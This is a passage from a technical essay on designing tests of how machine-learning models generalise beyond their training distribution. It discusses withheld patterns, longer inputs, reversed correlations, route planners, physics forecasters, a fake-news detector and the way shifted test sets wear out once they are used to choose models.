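The controls support the idea that the network learned the missing answers through later steps. When it predicted only one step, its accuracy on Rule D's hidden patterns was about 62.5%, the score from always giving the most common answer. Rounding its predictions to 0 or 1 before reusing them removed most of the benefit, because small changes in a prediction no longer carried through smoothly to later rows. When the patterns were hidden only in the first step, later steps corrected them directly and every run succeeded. But these controls used Rule D, and the proof that similarity methods fail applies only to XOR. Gray also tried rounding with another three-cell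 rule, on six patterns for which a vote among the nearest three gives the wrong answer. Ten of 60 runs still succeeded, so smooth feedback helps a lot but isn't essential.

Gray also checked the XOR rule with equations instead of a network, treating the value of each hidden cell as an unknown and solving for it from the visible cells. One step gave no equations, but two steps gave about 31 equations for 12.5 unknowns on average, enough to determine every hidden value. "Never seen" in the title therefore applies only to direct labels. The task is very different from the frozen-bit test, where nothing in the data could determine the answer.

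During training on XOR, accuracy on the hidden pattern stayed near 0% (guessing would give 50%) until accuracy on the visible patterns passed about 85%. The network at first gave the hidden pattern the wrong label, as both the similarity methods and the preference for low degree would predict. In many runs, indirect evidence then led it to the correct label. Gray also fitted a formula to two successful networks' outputs for all eight patterns and confirmed that the networks computed XOR.

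Hiding more patterns eventually removes too much evidence. With Rule D, all ten runs succeeded when 14 of the 32 patterns were hidden, and none did when 16 were.

Gray applied the same idea to chains of two operations on whole numbers, leaving out one of 49 possible pairs of operations in each experiment. The transformers averaged 41.8% on the missing pair, compared with 4.3% for the best similarity method. On the seven pairs Gray reports in detail, a program that first worked out each operation from the training examples and then tried every pair scored at least 99.2%. The training data therefore contained nearly everything needed to predict the missing pair, but the transformers learned only part of it.

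Withholding a pattern from training reveals whether a predictor relies on similarity to training examples. It is less useful for detecting a predictor that handles every short pattern correctly but fails when it must apply the rule many more times.

### Recurrent networks on longer sequences

Testing on longer inputs can reveal that failure. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a list of numbers called the hidden state from each step to the next. In their task, streaming parity, the network reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and should output 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. The training set contained all sequences of up to ten symbols, only 2,046 in total. After training, a network with 100 hidden units gave correct outputs for sequences of up to 10,000 symbols.

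The network's loss on longer sequences stayed high while the training loss fell, then dropped suddenly at all lengths. To find out why, Van Rossem and Saxe treated each distinct hidden state as a state of a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads symbols. Streaming parity needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". Early in training the network used a separate hidden state for each training sequence, but many of these states later merged.

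The proposed mechanism relies on nearby hidden states producing similar outputs. For example, the sequences 1 and 100 both contain an odd number of 1s, so the network should give the same output when the same continuation follows either one. If it already handles one of them correctly, moving the other's hidden state closer corrects its outputs for many continuations at once. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the training loss by merging the two hidden states, even though the loss doesn't measure performance on longer sequences.

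Van Rossem and Saxe derive an approximate condition for a merger. The two sequences must require the same output after every continuation in the training data, and

C < N · G^(n − m)

N is the number of continuations, m is the length of the shorter sequence, and n is the length of the shortest continuation. G is below 1 and measures how much the starting weights shrink the distance between hidden states at each step. C is an unknown constant that depends on the network. More data increases N. When m is larger than n, smaller starting weights or longer sequences increase the power of G. If G is 0.5, increasing m by one doubles the right-hand side.

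The experiments were consistent with this account. In all 103,460 pairs of states that merged, both states required the same outputs after every continuation. When the researchers varied the size of the training set and the starting weights, accuracy on sequences of 100 symbols jumped from 50% to 100% at a sharp boundary. Every network had fitted its training set, so the researchers could not tell from the training result which side of the boundary a network was on.

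That comparison used only 30 long sequences per setting. A perfect score on 30 sequences still allows an error rate of up to 9.5% at 95% confidence, so the automaton is better evidence that a network learned the exact rule. But a finite number of states alone doesn't show that it did. An automaton with only 22 states could track the length and parity of a sequence for ten symbols and then always output 0. It would fit all the training data but fail on longer sequences. Van Rossem and Saxe ruled this out for the network they examined by combining its redundant states, which left the two-state parity automaton.

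The model of merging is deliberately simple, covering pairs of nearby states and leaving out noise and interactions among larger groups. The researchers found similar behaviour with other randomly generated automata and with a different activation function. In a transformer trained on a subtraction task, they found mergers in the attention patterns but no clear ones in the hidden states.

### Transformers on longer parities

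Transformers have done much worse on this task. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain a puzzling case, in which a transformer must decide whether a string of a's and b's contains an even number of a's and no more than k of them. Under an influential theory, transformers can learn a task from short strings and apply it to longer ones if the task can be expressed in C-RASP, a language that works mainly by counting symbols. C-RASP can express this task for any k, yet according to Zetzsche and colleagues, transformers in earlier experiments failed on longer strings even with k = 50.

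Their explanation is that a task learnable in principle may still require an enormous amount of data. They prove that a number of training strings exponential in k is enough. A polynomial number is enough for checking whether a string contains more than k a's, and also for checking whether it both meets that condition and contains more a's than b's. In their experiments, transformers did much better at longer lengths on these two tasks than on parity. The failure on parity is compatible with the theory, but the proof gives only an upper limit on the data needed, so it doesn't show that every training method needs exponentially many strings.

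*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) studies tasks in which a model updates a state one step at a time and writes out each result. When exactly one action leads from any given state to any other, training on short problems gave nearly perfect accuracy on much longer ones. In a harder class of tasks, the model could only handle problems up to a constant multiple of the training length. Streaming parity belongs to the easier class, because a 0 always keeps the state and a 1 always changes it. A transformer that writes down the running parity therefore has a better chance on long sequences than one that must answer immediately.

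### Designing a length test

A longer random sequence usually also contains more 1s. A sequence of 100 random bits has about fifty, while a training sequence of ten bits has at most ten. If a network fails on the longer sequence, the tester can't tell whether the length or the number of 1s caused it. Limiting the number of 1s, as in the task with at most k a's, isolates the effect of length. For example, the tester can use a sequence of 100 bits with only five 1s.

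Random long sequences can also miss rare patterns. Suppose a network loses the running parity after thirty 0s in a row. A random sequence of 10,000 symbols has about a five in a million chance of containing such a run, so the tester should include long runs deliberately.

Testing several lengths shows where accuracy begins to fall. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) reports results for models that were each trained on five input sizes from 8 to 32 and tested at 19 sizes up to 256, with 1,024 fresh examples at each size. For a given task and seed, all the architectures had the same training and test data. Each configuration's score was the greatest length that any of its five seeds handled. This is a sensible way to measure what an architecture can do, but a developer who trains only one model should expect it to do worse.

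No finite test can rule out failure at every longer length unless the tester knows something about the model. According to *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), two transformers of fixed numerical precision that agree on every string up to a certain length agree on all strings. A tester could therefore rule out failure on longer strings by checking every string up to that length, provided that a transformer of the same kind can compute the true rule. In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) study how long the training sequences must be. They prove that a transformer generalises to longer inputs when shorter inputs seen in training can reproduce its internal behaviour on the longer ones. More complex tasks need richer training data for this to happen.

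### Reversing a correlation

The tests described so far include inputs that training left out. A tester can instead keep the same inputs and change how often each appears. The ten-bit parity task from *The Geometry of Logic*, introduced earlier, has two test sets that contain the same 64 inputs in different proportions. The five irrelevant "nuisance" bits all share one value, which matches the label in 80% of the examples in training and in one test set, but in only 20% of the examples in the other test set.

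The training set used ten of the 32 possible settings of the relevant bits. Each setting appeared four times with the nuisance value that matched its label and once with the other value. Lopes, Li and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with STRAT, their modified version, which keeps the values it processes separate from the information that controls the processing. They used ten seeds for each.

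| Network | Accuracy at 80% agreement | Accuracy at 20% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 84.56% | 44.81% |
| STRAT | 96.94% | 97.12% |

Since both test sets are mixtures of agreeing and disagreeing inputs, we can calculate the accuracy on each group. If a is the accuracy on agreeing inputs and b the accuracy on disagreeing ones, then for the transformer

0.8a + 0.2b = 84.56%
0.2a + 0.8b = 44.81%

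The solution is a = 97.8% and b = 31.6%. These values are close to the 100% and 31.3% that a predictor would score if it memorised the ten training settings and copied the nuisance value for the other 22. But the standard error of the transformer's second score is 10 percentage points, so the standard deviation between its seeds was about 32 points. Some networks must have relied on the nuisance value much more than others, and the average may not describe any of them well.

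STRAT's accuracies on the two groups are almost equal, at 96.9% and 97.2%, so it relied very little on the nuisance value. Its averages and standard errors are exactly what would result if nine seeds each got two of the 64 inputs wrong and the tenth got one wrong.

The comparison also gave both networks a substantial hint by marking each bit as part of the relevant group or the nuisance group. The test therefore measures whether a network uses these markers when it could rely on a correlation instead. It doesn't show that STRAT could find the relevant bits without them.

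Reversing a correlation exposes reliance on the feature the tester chose, but not on other features that keep the same relationship with the label in both test sets. A small drop in accuracy can also be misleading. In the same paper, the transformer scored 62.01% on the standard test for a different rule and 61.99% on a shifted version, so its accuracy was stable but poor. The tester should look at the level of accuracy as well as the change.

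### Choosing a design

The table sets out which failures each design can detect.

| Design | What the tester changes | Wrong rule it exposes | Wrong rule it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen bit | One bit never varies in training | Ignores that bit | Misuses other bits |
| Withheld combination, no indirect evidence | Some combinations of bits never appear in training | Fits the seen inputs with a lower-degree function | Happens to agree with the true rule on those combinations |
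| Withheld pattern, indirect evidence | One pattern has no direct labels | Copies the answer from similar patterns | Fails when the rule applies over more steps |
| Longer inputs | Test sequences exceed the training lengths | Works only up to a certain length | Fails on rare patterns, such as long runs of 0s |
| Reversed correlation | An irrelevant feature changes its relationship with the label | Relies on that feature | Relies on a different irrelevant feature |

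## Tasks with no natural uniform distribution

Parity has an obvious uniform distribution, because every input is a string of a fixed number of bits and every string has a correct label. Most tasks have neither property. An image with random pixels is almost always noise, and a random string of letters is almost always gibberish, so there is no correct label to test a predictor against. A tester working with photographs, articles or maps has to construct a second distribution to use in place of U, and the measured error depends on that choice.

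### "Uniform" depends on the description

Even for whole numbers, there is more than one uniform distribution. A tester can make every value from 1 to 999,999 equally likely, or choose a length from one to six digits with equal probability and then pick a number of that length.

| Digits | Share if all values are equally likely | Share if all lengths are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0009% | 16.7% |
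| 2 | 0.009% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 9% | 16.7% |
| 6 | 90% | 16.7% |

Suppose the task is to say whether a number of up to six digits is divisible by 7. One model is wrong on exactly the numbers below 1,000, and another on exactly the six-digit numbers. Their error rates are 0.1% and 90% if all values are equally likely, but 50% and 16.7% if all lengths are equally likely, so the ranking reverses.

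The same problem arises with positions on a map. If customers are equally likely to live anywhere in a circular town, a quarter of them live within half the radius of the centre. If all distances from the centre are equally likely, half of them do. Parity involved a similar choice between weighting every input equally and weighting every count of −1s equally, but there the first option had a clear meaning as the fraction of all inputs, whereas "the fraction of all news articles" has no clear meaning.

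A tester should therefore state which features of the input vary, over what range, and how often each value occurs. The second distribution doesn't have to be uniform in any sense, and neither sampling method in the logic-problem study was. The grid procedure works with any two fixed distributions, as long as the same rule gives the correct answers under both. The error still follows a straight line as the proportion of each distribution in the mixture changes.

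### Coloured digits

The simplest replacement for U changes how often one irrelevant feature agrees with the label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced a well-known example that uses images of handwritten digits. Each label indicates whether the digit is in the range 0–4 or 5–9, but a random 25% of the labels are reversed. Each image is then coloured red or green to match its label, except for a certain share that are given the wrong colour. This share, the flip rate, is 10% in one half of the training data, 20% in the other half, and 90% in the test data.

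*Fishr* (2021) notes that a model using only shape can reach 75% accuracy at any flip rate. A model using only colour is right on 85% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training favours colour because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the task to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and finds that the ordinary predictor is wrong 90% of the time when the correlation between colour and label reverses.

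Each flip rate is a mixture of images whose colour matches the label and images whose colour doesn't, so a fixed predictor's accuracy again follows a straight line. A test at a single flip rate can be badly misleading, as three invented predictors show:

| Predictor | 5% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 90% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses colour only | 95% | 80% | 70% | 10% |
| Uses colour on two thirds of images, shape on the rest | 88% | 78% | 72% | 32% |
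| Uses shape only, with some misreadings | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% |

At a flip rate of 20%, the predictors rank in the opposite order to their ranking at 90%. At 30%, the second predictor ranks first, although it does worse than guessing when the correlation reverses.

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function*, found this pattern in trained networks. They trained at flip rates of 0% and 10% with two methods that penalise a network for behaving differently on the two parts of the training data. They ran each of five penalty strengths 500 times. As the penalty grew, worst-case accuracy across flip rates improved, but accuracy at a flip rate of 20% fell. A developer who tested only at 20% would have chosen the networks that relied most on colour. At 30%, a weak penalty appeared best, but the worst-case accuracy of the networks it produced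 was below that of guessing.

A test at 90% would have prevented both mistakes. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that ordinary training does well on accuracy at 10% and 20% but fails at 90%.

However, the original task is not a pure covariate shift, because the best label for the same image can change between training and testing. When an image's shape and colour point to different labels, the colour is right 75% of the time at a flip rate of 10%, but only 3.6% of the time at 90%. A model that uses colour in training is therefore making good use of the data. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes a version that avoids this problem. Its labels always follow the digit, and a program creates the correlation by keeping some combinations of digit and colour more often than others. That version is a better model for a train–test grid, because the true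 rule stays the same and relying on colour is always a mistake.

### Route planners trained on uniform maps

Researchers who train neural networks to plan delivery routes do have a standard uniform distribution, in which customers are equally likely to be anywhere in a square. In *MixRoute*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well networks trained only on this distribution handle others. (The "mix" in the name refers to a component of the network, not to the training data.) They built 179 shifted test sets for three routing problems, varying customer positions, order sizes, vehicle capacity and delivery times. Each set has 128 problems with 100 locations or customers.

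A planner's score is its gap, the percentage by which its routes are longer than a conventional solver's. A negative gap means the planner's routes are shorter. The table gives results for vehicles with limited capacity. POMO is the planner that MixRoute modifies, and AMDKD-POMO is a related planner that was trained on several kinds of map.

| Planner | Training maps | Gap on uniform maps | Gap on thin rings | Average gap, all categories |
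|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | Uniform | −0.93% | 43.25% | 2.83% |
| AMDKD-POMO | Several kinds | −0.83% | 5.06% | 1.41% |
| MixRoute | Uniform | −1.03% | −3.26% | 0.72% |

The gaps of POMO and MixRoute differ by a tenth of a percentage point on uniform maps but by more than 46 points on maps where all the customers lie in a thin ring, even though both planners were trained on the same distribution. Uniform sampling would practically never produce a ring map. If the ring covered a tenth of the square, the chance that 100 random customers all fell inside it would be one in 10¹⁰⁰.

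MixRoute differs from POMO in its normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values. POMO uses one type of normalisation, and MixRoute learns how to combine three. In Yi and colleagues' control experiments, the gap averaged over the shifted categories was 3.17% for POMO, 1.06% for POMO with batch normalisation in place of its usual type, and 0.88% for MixRoute. Replacing one type with another therefore gave about 92% of the improvement, which suggests that the change of type explains most of it, although Yi and colleagues attribute it to the mixing.

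Varied training maps may still be useful. AMDKD-POMO did better than MixRoute on maps with very uneven clusters and on maps with customers crowded into one corner, and Yi and colleagues attribute this to AMDKD-POMO's more varied training. But they used published versions of the competing planners, which differ from MixRoute in both network and training data. Training MixRoute itself on several kinds of map would separate the two effects. MixRoute also did worse than POMO when the width of the delivery windows changed, with a gap of about 12.6% compared with 7.7%.

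### A grid for physical simulations

*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a full train–test grid. It tests networks that forecast how a physical field, such as the height of a wave, changes over time. Each network takes five frames as input and predicts the next ones. A simulator computes the correct answer for any starting field, so unusual inputs are as easy to label as ordinary ones.

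They varied two features of the input, with five settings each:

- **Time between frames.** The network receives every frame of the simulation, or every second, third, fourth or fifth.
- **Complexity of the starting field.** For waves, for example, the field starts with one to five bumps.

This gives 25 test cells. The training data came from only three of them, which pair the second setting of one feature with the second of the other, the third with the third, and the fourth with the fourth. The researchers compared three training mixtures of equal size, one weighted towards the simplest of these three cells, one balanced, and one weighted towards the most complex. They repeated this for eight types of physical system, five network designs, four versions of each design and five ways of measuring over time, which gave 60,000 measurements.

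The table gives the average error relative to the size of the true field, so 0.24 means an error 24% as large as the field.

| Test cells | Number | Mostly simple training | Balanced training | Mostly complex training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 3 | 0.240 | 0.225 | 0.224 |
| New combinations of familiar settings | 6 | 0.298 | 0.282 | 0.283 |
| Unfamiliar time between frames | 6 | 0.436 | 0.428 | 0.424 |
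| Unfamiliar complexity | 6 | 0.304 | 0.287 | 0.288 |
| Both unfamiliar | 4 | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.416 |

An unfamiliar time between frames raised the error far more than an unfamiliar starting field did. For waves, the error was about nine times as high as on the training cells, whether the frames were further apart than in training or closer together. Less changes between frames that are closer together, so the forecast should if anything be easier. The networks had probably learned something specific to the time steps in their training data.

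Chu and colleagues also divide each error by the same network's error on the training cells. Complex training looks worse by this measure. For an unfamiliar time between frames, the average ratio rose from 4.33 with mostly simple training to 4.98 with mostly complex training, although the error itself fell from 0.436 to 0.424. The ratio rose because the networks improved even more on the cells they had trained on. With balanced training, the mean ratio was about 4.8 but the median was only 1.9, because a minority of cases had very large ratios. For a user who cares about accurate forecasts, the errors are more useful to look at first.

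The overall average also depends on the description. With balanced training, the average error is 0.33 over all 25 cells but 0.26 over the nine cells with familiar settings. Adding more extreme settings to the grid would change the average even with the same networks. The individual cells are more informative. For example, compared with balanced training, complex training lowered the error by 9.5% in the training cell with the longest time steps and most complex fields, but raised it by 7.6% in the one with the shortest steps and simplest fields.

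### A fake-news detector and its threshold

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of about 45,000 real and fake news articles. The real ones all come from Reuters, and the fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A model can therefore score well by recognising Reuters' style without judging whether an article is true. Verma removed the agency's name, the subject labels and duplicate articles, but the difference in style remained. Even after he deleted the thousand most informative words, a simple linear model reached an F1 score of 0.926.

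F1 combines precision (P), the share of articles flagged as fake that really are fake, and recall (R), the share of fake articles that the model flags.

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Verma trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on one set of subjects and tested it on others. For example, the training articles included real political news, while the real articles in the test were world news. The table compares results on this topic-disjoint split with results on a random split, averaged over five seeds.

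| Measure | Random split | Topic-disjoint split |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at the usual threshold | 0.999 | 0.258 |
| F1 with the original share of fake articles | 0.999 | 0.686 |
| F1 at the best possible threshold | 0.999 | 0.805 |
| Average precision | 1.000 | 0.861 |
| ROC-AUC | 1.000 | 0.946 |

The last two rows measure how well the model ranks the articles. DistilBERT gives each article a score and flags it as fake if the score is above a threshold. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random fake article gets a higher score than a random real one. If the scores of all the real articles rise but stay below those of the fake ones, the ranking remains perfect. But many real articles may now be flagged as fake, sharply reducing precision.

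In one run, the model flagged 99.9% of the fake articles but also about 77% of the real ones. Its precision was only 0.149, partly because fake articles made up 11.9% of the new test set, compared with 46.1% of the random split. This difference alone lowers F1. A model that flags every article has an F1 of 0.63 on the random split and 0.21 on the new test set.

The best threshold would have raised F1 from 0.258 to 0.805, recovering about three quarters of the drop. This is an upper limit on what a new threshold could achieve, because finding the best one requires labelled articles from the new subjects. The rest of the drop comes from poorer ranking and from the lower share of fake articles, which makes a high F1 harder to reach at any threshold. Restoring the original share recovers more than half of the drop, but the two corrections overlap, so their gains can't be added.

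Average precision depends on the share of fake articles, although Verma treats it as unaffected. A random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.46 on the first test set and 0.12 on the second. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on that share, so its fall from 1.000 to 0.946 is better evidence that the model became worse at telling the articles apart.

The F1 of the best of four linear models fell much less, from 0.991 to 0.807. A developer who used the random split would have chosen DistilBERT. The validation data would not have revealed the problem, because they came from the training subjects, and DistilBERT's F1 on them was 0.9999. A split by date would not have revealed it either, because DistilBERT still had an F1 of 0.992 on later articles from the same sources.

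Verma also tested the models on short political statements from LIAR, a separate collection. The models' ROC-AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, and all of them were less accurate than always answering "real". The statements average 18 words and the articles 415, so the difference in length may partly explain the poor results. The topic-disjoint split also changes more than the topic, because an article's subject label is related to its source and date as well.

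### Language models with unknown training data

For commercial language models, a tester can choose the test distributions (the columns of a grid) but usually doesn't know the training distribution (the row). In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, discussed earlier, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 fell from at least 94% on chains of up to 128 steps to about 77% at 1,024. Their training data are not public, so we don't know whether the longer chains are less similar to those data than the shorter ones are.

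Accuracy can also fall because mistakes accumulate over more steps. If a model is right 94% of the time at 128 steps, makes independent mistakes at a constant rate per step, and any mistake spoils the answer, it will be right only about 61% of the time at 1,024 steps. A model that follows the same rule at every length could therefore lose that much accuracy or more. To show that the rule itself changes, a tester would have to look at the individual steps.

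### Do unnatural inputs matter?

A developer could reasonably object to using the shifted error as a forecast of performance, because the test inputs may not occur in real use. A 43% gap on maps with customers arranged in a thin ring doesn't affect a delivery company whose customers are never arranged that way. The best forecast comes from inputs like the ones the model will receive, in the same proportions.

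This is a poor defence of a claim about what the model has learned. The claim that a model detects fake news applies to world news as well as political news, but Verma's results support only the narrower claim that the model can tell Reuters articles from those of certain websites. Which inputs are fair tests depends on the claim. A random string of letters is neither true nor false, so a fake news detector's failure on it is not evidence against the detector. Customers arranged in a ring are a fair test of a planner that is said to solve routing problems, because they have a shortest route like any other map, and the planner should find a good one.

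Unnatural inputs can also reveal a weakness that matters in ordinary use. A test at a flip rate of 90% shows that a model depends on colour, even though nobody expects the link between colour and label to reverse completely. That model will also lose accuracy if the flip rate drifts from 10% to 30%, which is much more likely than a reversal.

### Why a shifted test set wears out

A shifted test is most useful when it has had no influence on the model. If a developer compares many models on it and keeps the best, that model's measured error will be too low on average, as with any test used for selection. A larger test set would reduce this bias, but the developer would still have fitted the model to one particular shift.

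For example, on coloured digits with a flip rate of 90%, a model that uses the colours in reverse has an accuracy of 90%, well above the 75% that shape alone allows. A developer who chose models by this test could pick one that depends on colour as much as before, but in the opposite direction. Readers therefore need to know how researchers chose their settings. According to *Fishr*, the original experiment used a random search over 50 trials to pick settings such as a penalty weight of about 91,257. If that search had used the reversed test images, the result on them would not be an independent check.

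Testing on held-out training data doesn't replace testing on shifted data. Ye and colleagues trained on two of three sets of coloured digits and tested on the third, holding out each set in turn. Ordinary training scored higher every time because colour predicted the label well in all three sets, even though the alternative had better worst-case accuracy.

A further proposed check uses only the training data. It calculates how the last part of the network would change if one training set were given slightly more weight. If this change differs a lot between sets, the network probably relies on a feature whose link to the label varies. In experiments with coloured digits, this measure's correlation with worst-case accuracy ranged from −0.84 to −0.98. But the check can't detect reliance on a feature whose link to the label is the same in every training set and changes only later.

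The safest approach is to prepare several kinds of shift, use some to choose the model, and keep different kinds for the final test. A developer who has chosen a route planner by its results on thin rings would learn little from testing it on thick ones, and should reserve something like clustered or striped maps. If the final result leads the developer to change the model, the next version needs a new test. Public benchmarks become less reliable in the same way, even when each team uses them only once, because researchers read the published scores and build on the methods that did best.
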